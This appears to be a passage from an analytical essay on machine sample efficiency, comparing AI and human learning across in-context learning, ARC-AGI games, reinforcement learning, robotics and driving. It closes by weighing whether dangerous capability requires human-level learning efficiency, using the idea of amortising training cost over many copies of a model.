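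AI systems now contribute to this work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. This 2% improvement is small, but entrants had already optimised the recipe heavily.

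Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about a century at 11% a year, or about 24 years at 1.6-fold a year. Both rates mostly reflect a period when developers could get more text and had little reason to use less. Progress on Slowrun was much faster once people tried to save text however much computation that took, but its entrants started with known techniques such as averaging models, and the latest gains are smaller.

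Nobody has published a measurement of how sample efficiency has changed in frontier models. Loss curves such as those OpenAI and Anthropic have published can't by themselves show whether a model improved because it learns more from the same text, because it is bigger, or because it had more or better text. To measure sample efficiency, a developer would have to train models with old and new methods on the same fixed text, at several sizes, and publish how much text each method needed to reach the same loss. The Slowrun entrants do this with 100 million tokens, but nobody has published such a comparison with trillions.

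## Learning from examples in the prompt

Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, but a trained language model can sometimes learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Critics in the 2010s had little reason to expect this. The networks of that time learned each task through many small changes to their parameters and stopped learning when training ended, so Marcus could cite "schmister", a word anyone can understand from a one-line definition, as something deep learning had no way to learn.

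### Unfamiliar characters

The standard test of learning from one example was Omniglot, which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) used in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. It contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the main task, a person or program sees one example of each of 20 unfamiliar characters from the same alphabet, then must match a new drawing by someone else to one of the 20.

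People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, and a convolutional network did so 13.5% of the time. Lake and colleagues' own program did slightly better than people, at 3.3%, but it had built-in knowledge of how pen strokes combine into characters.

Four years later they reviewed the field in *The Omniglot challenge: a 3-year progress report* (2019). Other researchers had reported very low error rates, but mostly on an easier version in which the 20 characters came from different alphabets. On the original task, a popular kind of network still had an error rate of 13.7%, which rose to about 30% when it was trained on only five alphabets. One network beat people, but only with extra training data. Researchers had made much less progress on the other Omniglot tasks, such as drawing new examples of a character or inventing new characters in the style of an alphabet.

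Some of these networks already adapted without changing their parameters, by comparing the new drawing with the examples, but their designers had trained them specifically to compare characters. GPT-3's results in 2020 were surprising partly because nobody had trained it specifically to learn from examples.

### How the prompt affects a model

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) identified one way that earlier text changes a model's predictions in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If a story mentions Captain Ferreira and the word "Captain" appears again a page later, a component called an induction head finds the earlier "Captain" and makes the word that followed it, "Ferreira", more likely. Other heads seem to match text that is only similar, which is closer to following an example. The evidence was strong for small models and more indirect for large ones.

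Pretraining rewards learning from examples in context because ordinary text is full of lists, tables and question-and-answer pages. A model that uses the pattern in the first few entries predicts the rest better.

Brown and colleagues measured the effect in GPT-3 by varying the number of examples in the prompt. Here "few" means 64 examples for the trivia questions and 50 for the sums.

| Task | No examples | One example | Few examples |
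|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |

Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones did. But on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even with examples.

GPT-3 could process only about 2,000 tokens at a time. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could process a million. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested it with hundreds or thousands of examples per task. Its performance on many tasks, including translation into Kurdish and Tamil, kept improving as examples were added.

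*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested models on Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers. Very little Kalamang text is online, so a model's training data would contain hardly any. The models had a linguist's grammar of the language, a word list and about 400 translated sentences to work from. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and measured how closely the characters in a translation matched a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Within months Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its prompt, was about level with that person when translating into Kalamang but still behind when translating into English. The human score comes from one learner,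 so it is only a rough standard.

### Puzzles with a hidden rule

The longest record of how well machines adapt to unfamiliar problems comes from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles Chollet designed to test intelligence, which he defines as efficient learning. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. It might fill every closed shape with yellow and leave the open ones alone. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

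ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, looks the same as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds on one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but up to ten people tried each one, so a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them all.

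| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | About 20% | – |
| 2024 | Competition winner | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3-preview | Over 75% | – |
| 2025 | Competition winner | – | 24% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Competition winner | – | 91.25% |

The 2026 model scores come from ARC Prize, and the latest competition score comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Competition entries must run offline on a separate private set of puzzles, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.

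Pretraining on more text did little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet put GPT-3 at 0% and GPT-4o, four years later, at 5%. Scores jumped with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They can propose a rule, check it against every example and try another if it fails. They get the same examples as earlier models but do far more computation on each one.

That was expensive at first. The foundation initially estimated that o3-preview cost about $20 a puzzle, and later raised that estimate. The 2025 competition winner cost 20 cents a puzzle on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from the company Poetiq that solved over 40% of ARC-AGI-1 for less than a cent a puzzle.

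The scores don't all measure learning from the prompt, though. The competition winners of 2024 and 2025 used test-time training, which adjusts the model's parameters on the examples in each puzzle. Frontier models may also have trained on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC, but the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the training data. It also points out that a developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions. A model trained this way may need little adaptation to solve a supposedly new puzzle.

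### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to make that kind of preparation harder. It replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. An easy opening level introduces the game, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

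The games avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys or flowers. Designers also had to make each game different from the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The public can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are for testing commercial models, and a further 55 are for the competition. These hidden games are harder and use mostly different mechanics.

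The score depends on how many actions the player needs, including those it spends finding out what is going on. For each completed level:

level score = (human actions / machine's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 actions scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A machine that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions on those three levels, it scores 10%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so using very few actions on the early levels can't make up for failing the later ones.

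The foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, and for each level it used the middle performer among those who completed it as the baseline, such as the third best of five. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that, for each game, some people can solve it. Someone who got stuck on a few games would score well below 100%.

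When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Scores since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, and condenses the record when it gets long.

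| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

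In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score when it kept its reasoning and could condense the record. In one game it went from failing after the first level to completing all six. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet objects to a harness built for the benchmark but not to general settings like these, which any customer can use. That seems right, since a person playing these games also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago.

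The most relevant result for premise 1 is in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The model had never played these games, and the people had a lifetime of experience to draw on. If premise 1 is about how much new data an already trained system needs, this result is a counterexample, at least for small games that people can learn in minutes.

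Developers may have trained their models on many similar games, which would explain some of the rise from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months. But *ARC-AGI-3* set out to test whether models could match human efficiency the first time they encountered a game, and several models now do or come very close.

The score also leaves out thinking. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without using actions, much as EfficientZero can play imagined games of Atari. GPT-6 Astra learned from fewer actions than the human testers, but its best run cost $18,817 for the 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of around nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved, so a solved game cost about $20. The model's cost per game was about 17 times as high.

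GPT-6 Astra sometimes cost less to run at higher reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, it scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost less because the model finished the games in fewer moves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the Provider Adapter the model scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, so remembering earlier work mattered more than thinking harder about each move.

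### Learning, or finding what is already there

Steven Byrnes has objected to the title of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al.). He would reserve the word "learning" for changes to a model's parameters, and suspects that a prompt often just points the model to a task it can already do. The paper had acknowledged that it was unclear whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognised tasks from its training.

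GPT-3's addition scores fit Byrnes's description. Nobody could learn arithmetic from scratch from 50 sums, so the examples probably showed the model what kind of answer to give. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found stronger evidence in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave models examples with randomly chosen labels, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative", and performance fell only slightly. The models were using the examples to recognise the task and the format, and largely ignoring which label each example had.

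Larger models' answers depend more on the labels in the examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) systematically reversed those labels. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers, while the largest began to give reversed ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that with enough examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro did nearly as well with reversed labels as with ordinary ones. A model can't do this by selecting the familiar task, because that would give the wrong answers. It could still be combining two familiar tasks, such as judging a review and then reversing the judgement.

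In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) removed familiar content altogether by training a small model only on number problems. Each prompt used a new, randomly chosen formula for turning 20 numbers into one, and the model had to infer the formula from examples. Its predictions were almost as accurate as those of least squares, the standard statistical method for this problem. The model couldn't have memorised the formulas, so it must have worked out the answers from the examples. But it had been trained extensively on exactly this kind of problem, so it had only learned how to learn this one narrow task.

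The Kalamang result lies in between. A model can't already know words that barely appear in its training text, so it must get them from the prompt. But *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences. The grammar explanations, which a human student would rely on, added very little.

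Success on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain as recognition. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. The elements were familiar, such as objects that move and block each other, but their combination was new and the model had to discover it by acting. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the same process explicit. Its harness, Schema, has a model write the rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, up from 13% without the harness, with no change to its parameters. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and Zeng and colleagues reran the games that went badly and kept the better score.

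This is close to what EMPA did, since EMPA also selects from a vast number of possible sets of rules, and few people would deny that it learns a game. When a model can choose among that many possibilities, the distinction between selecting and learning matters little for sample efficiency, which concerns only how much experience the learner needs. Byrnes has a point, though, because the distinction still matters for what the learner retains afterwards.

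### Are the puzzles a test of eyesight?

Another doubt about ARC is that people bring visual skills to it that models lack. Dubey and colleagues showed that people become much slower at a video game when its familiar visual cues are removed. ARC leaves out familiar pictures, but people still see shapes, holes and symmetry at a glance, while a language model usually receives a grid as a long list of numbers. If that is the main difficulty, the low scores of earlier years exaggerated the difference in learning between people and models.

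Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* They treated each puzzle as a task of turning one picture into another, and used a small image network with 18 million parameters. Without pretraining on text, it solved 54.5% of ARC-AGI-1. Combining it with a larger second network raised this to 60%, about the average human score. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained another small network from scratch in an hour and a half, representing positions in a way that preserves the grid's layout. Both projects also trained their networks on the test puzzles' examples, so neither shows learning from a prompt. But they suggest that a good representation of space replaces a great deal of other knowledge. Vakde also notes that the training puzzles contain every concept the test needs.

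The evidence conflicts on whether perception limits performance on ARC-AGI-3. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines performance. The foundation's paper says perception isn't the obstacle, citing a game on which a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97%. With the same harness, however, the model still scored 0% on another game. The first result shows that the model could perceive one game well enough, but settling the question would take many more games. Either way, current models get nearly everything right without human vision, so the argument is now mostly about how to interpret the earlier failures.

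### Where adaptation stops

Everything a model learns this way has to fit in its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. A frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game has 4,096 cells, so at one token per cell, a context of a million tokens holds about 240 frames. A single later level of one game takes people 50 actions. Condensing the history makes room but discards detail. Alexis Fox and colleagues instead keep the full history outside the context and let the model search it with code. According to Faisal, their approach won first place for papers in the 2026 competition.

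What the model learns also disappears when the session ends. A model that has mastered a game starts the next session as a beginner, unless someone saves its notes and puts them in the new prompt. Notes work well for rules and facts, but less well for skills that people acquire through practice and can't easily put into words. The model also has to reread them each session.

Deep skills are the hardest to learn from a prompt. Successful players of ARC-AGI-3 took a median of about eight minutes per game, whereas becoming a strong surgeon or Go player takes years. Lee Sedol's 50,000 games of Go, at around 200 moves each, come to 10 million moves. Even at one token per move, with none left for reasoning, that is ten times what a million-token context can hold. In a discussion with Byrnes, another commenter proposed a much more demanding test than ARC-AGI-3. A language model would have to become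 superhuman at Go from its prompt alone and recover quickly when opponents found a weakness.

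## Learning a new skill after pretraining

A prompt can't hold enough to teach a model surgery or Go, so a developer who wants a deep and lasting skill has to change the model's parameters in post-training. Marginal sample efficiency describes how much new data this takes. The criticism that AI needs too much data is strongest here, because neither evolution nor a childhood full of sights and sounds would explain why a pretrained model needs more new data than an educated adult does.

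In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel cites job listings from Mercor and Surge, which supply training data to AI developers. The companies are looking for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to write template market research. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and the industry that hires them earns billions of dollars a year. The model then attempts each practice task hundreds to thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

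This shows what developers buy, which may be more than a model needs. A developer might pay for the hundredth lawyer only to make a model slightly more reliable. Hundreds of lawyers also cover far more kinds of work than any one trainee learns. Measuring the need properly would mean training the same model on the work of one expert, then ten, then a hundred, and comparing each version with a person who had the same lessons. Patel cites no such comparison. It also isn't clear how much of the practice material comes from people. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, listed as an open question whether developers mostly paid people to build the practice tasks for models like OpenAI's o3 or had software generate them. Using software would make the tasks cheaper but wouldn't reduce the number a model needs.

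### What a pass or a fail can teach

The model needs many attempts because the reward for each one carries little information. In the usual method, the model makes a batch of attempts at a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the tokens in the better-than-average attempts more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. An attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the reward doesn't show which of them caused a failure.

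If the model succeeds with probability p, the result of one attempt carries at most

H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p) bits

One bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. A result that everyone could have predicted carries almost none.

| Chance of success | Most that one result can carry | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 5 |
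| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 bits | About 3,000 |

The last column matters because when every attempt in a batch fails, none is better than average and there is nothing to reinforce. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries needs hundreds of attempts to find something to learn from. Easy problems also teach little, since a model that succeeds 99 times in 100 gets the same 0.08 bits per attempt.

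*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) splits the uncertainty about what a model will write into three parts: the uncertainty about whether the answer will pass, the variety among passing answers, and the variety among failing ones. A pass-or-fail reward resolves only the first part, so it gives an elegant proof the same score as a clumsy one, and a near miss the same score as nonsense.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model gets about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. That is up to 30,000 bits from 10,000 tokens of text, compared with at most one bit from a reinforcement learning (RL) attempt of the same length. This comparison overstates pretraining's advantage, because the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that more than nine-tenths of a large model's error is unavoidable, but the remainder is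 still more than 2,000 bits.

Reinforcement learning works very well on language models, although by this reasoning it should barely work. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near perfection in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps, and that large gains sometimes appear within ten. It argues that the few bits reinforcement learning provides are all about what the developer wants, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting a web page is irrelevant to the task. In support, it notes that fine-tuning a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning. Such fine-tuning provides a signal at every token, so it should work much better if only the quantity of information mattered.

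The same essay concedes that a few bits can't change a model much. Reinforcement learning can perfect something the model already does occasionally, but it couldn't teach a language model English from scratch. Developers therefore begin with more ordinary training, on text that resembles the task, until the model succeeds often enough for rewards to be useful. Many of Patel's experts supply worked examples for this stage. If these examples raise a model's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, each later attempt can provide about 40 times as much information. The marginal data count should include both the examples and the attempts.

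### One problem, a million attempts

Some experiments seem to show the opposite of what Patel describes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model for mathematics on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

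The experiment was repeated with other problems, including one about the pressure of wind on a sail. Training on the sail problem also produced a large gain, but it can't have taught the model much mathematics. Before this training, the model could usually do every step except the final cube root, and 58% of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, although the answer key gave 12.8.

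Training on the sail problem alone still took many attempts. Each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts. The model was getting the expected answer nearly every time before step 100, after which each result carried almost no information, but its scores on other problems kept improving for more than a thousand steps. After about 1.4 million attempts, its working on the sail problem degenerated into multilingual gibberish, while its work on the test problems stayed readable and accurate. If a sample is an attempt with its reward, as is usual in reinforcement learning, this training was very sample-inefficient.

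Wang and colleagues found other signs that the training was bringing out existing ability. Rewarding the model only for varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised its MATH500 score by 27 points. Training on a single problem gave a gain of around 30 points or more for nearly every problem they tried. The two exceptions were problems on which the model rarely earned a reward, as the formula for H(p) would predict. With some problems, much of the gain may have come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format.

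In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. Since the problem contained no biology, the model must have learned its biology earlier. The s1 and LIMO projects instead fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples or fewer. A worked solution carries far more information than a pass or a fail, but a thousand of them still cover only a small part of mathematics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar case in which a stronger model had written the examples.

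### How much was already there

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, before and after reinforcement learning. The training raised the share of correct answers from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then had the untrained model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' choices differed. These substitutions changed only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright, I have this problem", while the untrained one often started calculating straight away. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain.

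So the untrained model could already carry out most of the steps. But Zhang and colleagues couldn't get the rest of the gain by simple tricks. Making the untrained model favour the solutions to which it already gave high probability brought no consistent improvement on these problems, and inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions. Four per cent of a typical answer is also about 250 tokens, which is enough for many real decisions. The training seems to have taught the model which step to take at certain points in a solution. It also made the model's answers less varied, so with 256 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 61.4% of them at least once, compared with 67.5% for the mixture of the two models.

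The small-data results still matter, since adults also learn quickly by building on what they already know. If a model needs only one problem to become much better at mathematics, the developer gets a cheap improvement wherever the ability came from, provided they can afford the computation for a million attempts.

But these experiments all concern mathematics and science, which pretraining text covers thoroughly. They don't show that a model can learn from few examples a skill that people seldom write down, such as how a particular kind of lawyer checks a contract. Developers hire experts for this kind of skill. AlphaZero learned from nothing through reinforcement learning, but it needed 40 million games. Patel's criticism still holds for skills that are mostly missing from the pretraining data, though nobody has measured how large the disadvantage is.

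### Learning on the job

People also learn skills by working. A deployed language model normally doesn't, because its parameters stay fixed and, as *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) puts it, the experience it accumulates "is simply discarded". Learning on the job is also harder than learning in a training run, because a customer makes a request once, while a developer can have a model attempt the same exercise a thousand times and compare the results.

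The simplest way to teach a model a new skill after pretraining doesn't change its parameters. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a system turns the feedback from each task into short written lessons, stores them outside the model, and retrieves the relevant ones when a similar task comes up. When the feedback consisted of corrections, one model's success rate on a single try rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. The paper gives good reasons not to change the parameters. Doing so requires expensive equipment and can erase older skills, and the developer has to repeat its safety tests after each change.

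Some systems learn after pretraining by changing the model's parameters. The method in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* extracts general lessons from records of ordinary use, then trains the model on a central server using only those records, so the developer doesn't need access to the customer's systems. *CLaaS* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to attempts collected while people use the model, with only one attempt per task. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares storing experience as text with changing parameters, under the same conditions, and suggests combining them because reinforcement learning can improve how a model uses its stored experience.

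This work weakens the claim that a trained model can't learn from experience. But the models still fall far short of a capable new employee, who improves steadily for months. A rise in success rate from 25% to 40% is useful, but an employee who still failed 60% of tasks after being corrected would soon lose the job. Bouchard's argument that a slow learner will struggle in jobs that keep changing is weaker than it was, but it still has some force.

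### Minutes of robot data

Robots are a harder test of marginal sample efficiency than chatbots because data on real movements is slow and expensive to collect. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, the largest pooled robot datasets hold about a million episodes. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas millions of hours of demonstrations haven't made robots good at complex, open-ended tasks.

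For short tasks, though, the amount of new data needed has become very small. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published by the robotics company Generalist AI in August 2026, describes a model that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The demonstration goes into the model's context, like an example in a chatbot's prompt, and the parameters don't change. Across ten tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, the model succeeded 59% of the time. With five minutes of demonstrations per task and ten small updates to its parameters, it succeeded 83% of the time.

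Those ten updates changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed. It had been in pretraining for more than eight months. Generalist AI trained the previous version, GEN-1, on over half a million hours of physical activity, none of it recorded on robots. Half a million hours is about 86 years of waking life. GEN-1 then needed about an hour of robot data for each result. As with language, the model first needs a very large amount of general experience, and then needs little further training to learn a new skill.

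Other groups report similarly small amounts:

- *HOST* (2026) describes a robot that learned new tasks from one video of a person and succeeded 62% of the time. The best rival system reached 56% after fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations per task, which took four to five hours to collect and train on.
- In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a robot practised plugging in an Ethernet cable for 15 minutes, or two hours including resets. Half of its attempts were then faster than any of the demonstrations by people operating the robot remotely.
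- *EXPO-FT* (2026) reports highly reliable performance on a range of difficult tasks after an average of 19.1 minutes of practice, although a person had to reset the scene after every attempt.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) contains the fairest comparison with people. The company had data on folding T-shirts with a small two-armed robot, but none for a pair of much heavier industrial arms. Its model folded shirts with the heavy arms as successfully as expert human operators who were also trying it on those arms for the first time. The operators had an average of 375 hours of remote-control experience. This ability to transfer a skill to a new body is close to the one Patel uses to show how much better people learn.

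These are mostly short tasks that the developers chose themselves, and people would do nearly all of them correctly after one demonstration. Success is much less common on some independent tests. In *The Imitator Game* (2026), the best model succeeded only 13% of the time in simulation when it had to imitate an unfamiliar task without any robot data for that task. Learning from a few robot demonstrations worked better, and 14 of 15 model variants got better at it when the number of pretraining tasks rose from 15 to 45. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* adds that a few hours of practice can make a robot better than its human demonstrators at one task, but the practice fixes only the failures that occur during it. The robot's parameters are then frozen, while its loads change and its parts wear out.

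### Driving and the size of the computer

Critics' most familiar comparison has long been driving. Patel says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Byrnes uses 30. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At 30 miles an hour, 30 hours of practice covers 900 miles, so Waymo's cars had driven about 300,000 times as far.

Most of that ratio has little to do with learning. The cars drove those miles without a human at the wheel, so they could already drive well when they started. The total measures how much people have used the service more than how much practice the software needed. The safety target is also much higher. Over about the same distance, Waymo counted 841 fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers, a reduction of 82%, or about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles compared with one every 260,000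 for people. A learner who drives 900 miles will almost certainly not have such a crash, but a company that wants to prevent them has to drive many millions of miles to find out whether it has succeeded.

Counting the teenager's earlier life shrinks the gap much further. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total comes to about 9 million hours, roughly 100 times the teenager's. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software, which at the same speed is about 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours.

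The LessWrong post attributes much of the remaining gap to the small computers in cars. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each if the rest of the system used none of it. The brain has more than 3,000 times as many connections as that model would have parameters. Under a scaling law like Chinchilla's, a model that small needs more data than a larger one to reach the same error, and no amount of data can bring its error below a certain level.

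Making an overtrained language model unlimited in size would cut the text it needs by a factor of 160, which gives a rough idea of how much size could explain. If driving followed the same curve, size could account for all of Waymo's hundredfold gap and would reduce Tesla's to about twentyfold. But the curve's constants come from predicting text and may be quite wrong for driving.

The explanation also has a weakness that better constants wouldn't fix. The computer in the car limits the size of the network that steers, but not of the networks a company trains in its data centres. Waymo and Tesla already use large simulated worlds for training, and Waymo's software has driven billions of simulated miles. If a very large model could learn to drive from a modest number of real miles, a company could train one in a data centre and use its output to train the small model in the car. The small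 model might need an enormous number of examples, but they wouldn't have to come from real miles.

Byrnes thinks companies haven't done this because no known algorithm can. If one could, Byrnes reasons, such a learner would have been far easier to build than what Waymo and Tesla built. The post's author doubts that it would have been easier, partly because even the right algorithm would probably produce a model too big for a car's computer.

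Robot arms offer a partial test of whether small onboard computers explain why machines need so much experience, because arms don't have to carry their computers. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let customers control their own robots with its models running on remote servers. Developers who can use remote servers still need huge amounts of general data, so small computers can't be the main reason. Byrnes's recipe of broad experience followed by brief practice now works for handling jars, cables and T-shirts, but it hasn't been shown to work for driving, where a success rate of 83%, or even 99%, at each junction would be far too low. Small computers probably make cars need more data, but the very low tolerance for error may matter at least as much.

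## Whether dangerous capability requires efficient learning

Premise 3 is that machines cannot become dangerously capable until they learn about as efficiently as people do. The safety conclusion depends mainly on this premise, since a large and lasting gap in learning efficiency is reassuring only if it stops machines from doing harm. It may not, because a developer can pay to train a model once and then copy it, and because an enormous amount of training data exists for some harmful skills.

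### Spreading the cost over copies

Suppose a skill takes a person 10,000 hours to learn, about five years of full-time work, and a model needs 1,000 times as much practice. Training the model then takes 10 million hours of experience, or more than 1,100 years. But the developer can copy the trained model. If the developer runs ten million copies, the training comes to one hour per copy, compared with 10,000 hours for each person who learns the skill.

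This is amortisation, and in the example only 1,000 copies are enough to bring the practice per copy down to what a person needs. The 1,100 years need not cause a long delay either, if the practice can run in parallel. AlphaStar played 13,300 years of StarCraft in 44 days.

Patel uses amortisation to explain why inefficient training can still be profitable. The economics are even better for an attacker, who may need only one copy of a model and usually has not paid to train it. Companies teach models to program because programmers are expensive, and an attacker who obtains one of these models pays only to run it. The skill also spreads beyond the company that paid for it. *The data black hole at the center of AI* cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Patel attributes this to progress coming mostly from data, which rivals can recover by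 collecting a leading model's answers.

The example leaves out whatever each copy has to learn for itself. With that included,

experience per copy = T/n + m

where T is the training that all copies share, n is the number of copies and m is what each copy must learn on the spot. Suppose a skilled person needs another 200 hours to get to know a particular workplace. If the model is 1,000 times worse at this too, each copy needs 200,000 hours, or 23 years around the clock, and making more copies doesn't help at all.

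Amortisation therefore defeats premise 3 for only some harms. The premise is plausible where m is large or where nobody can obtain T. It is much less plausible where the training data exists and the finished skill works almost anywhere.

A developer can supply T by collecting what people have written or by letting the model practise. Practice works best when software can check the result and failure has only minor consequences. The table sorts some dangers roughly on that basis.

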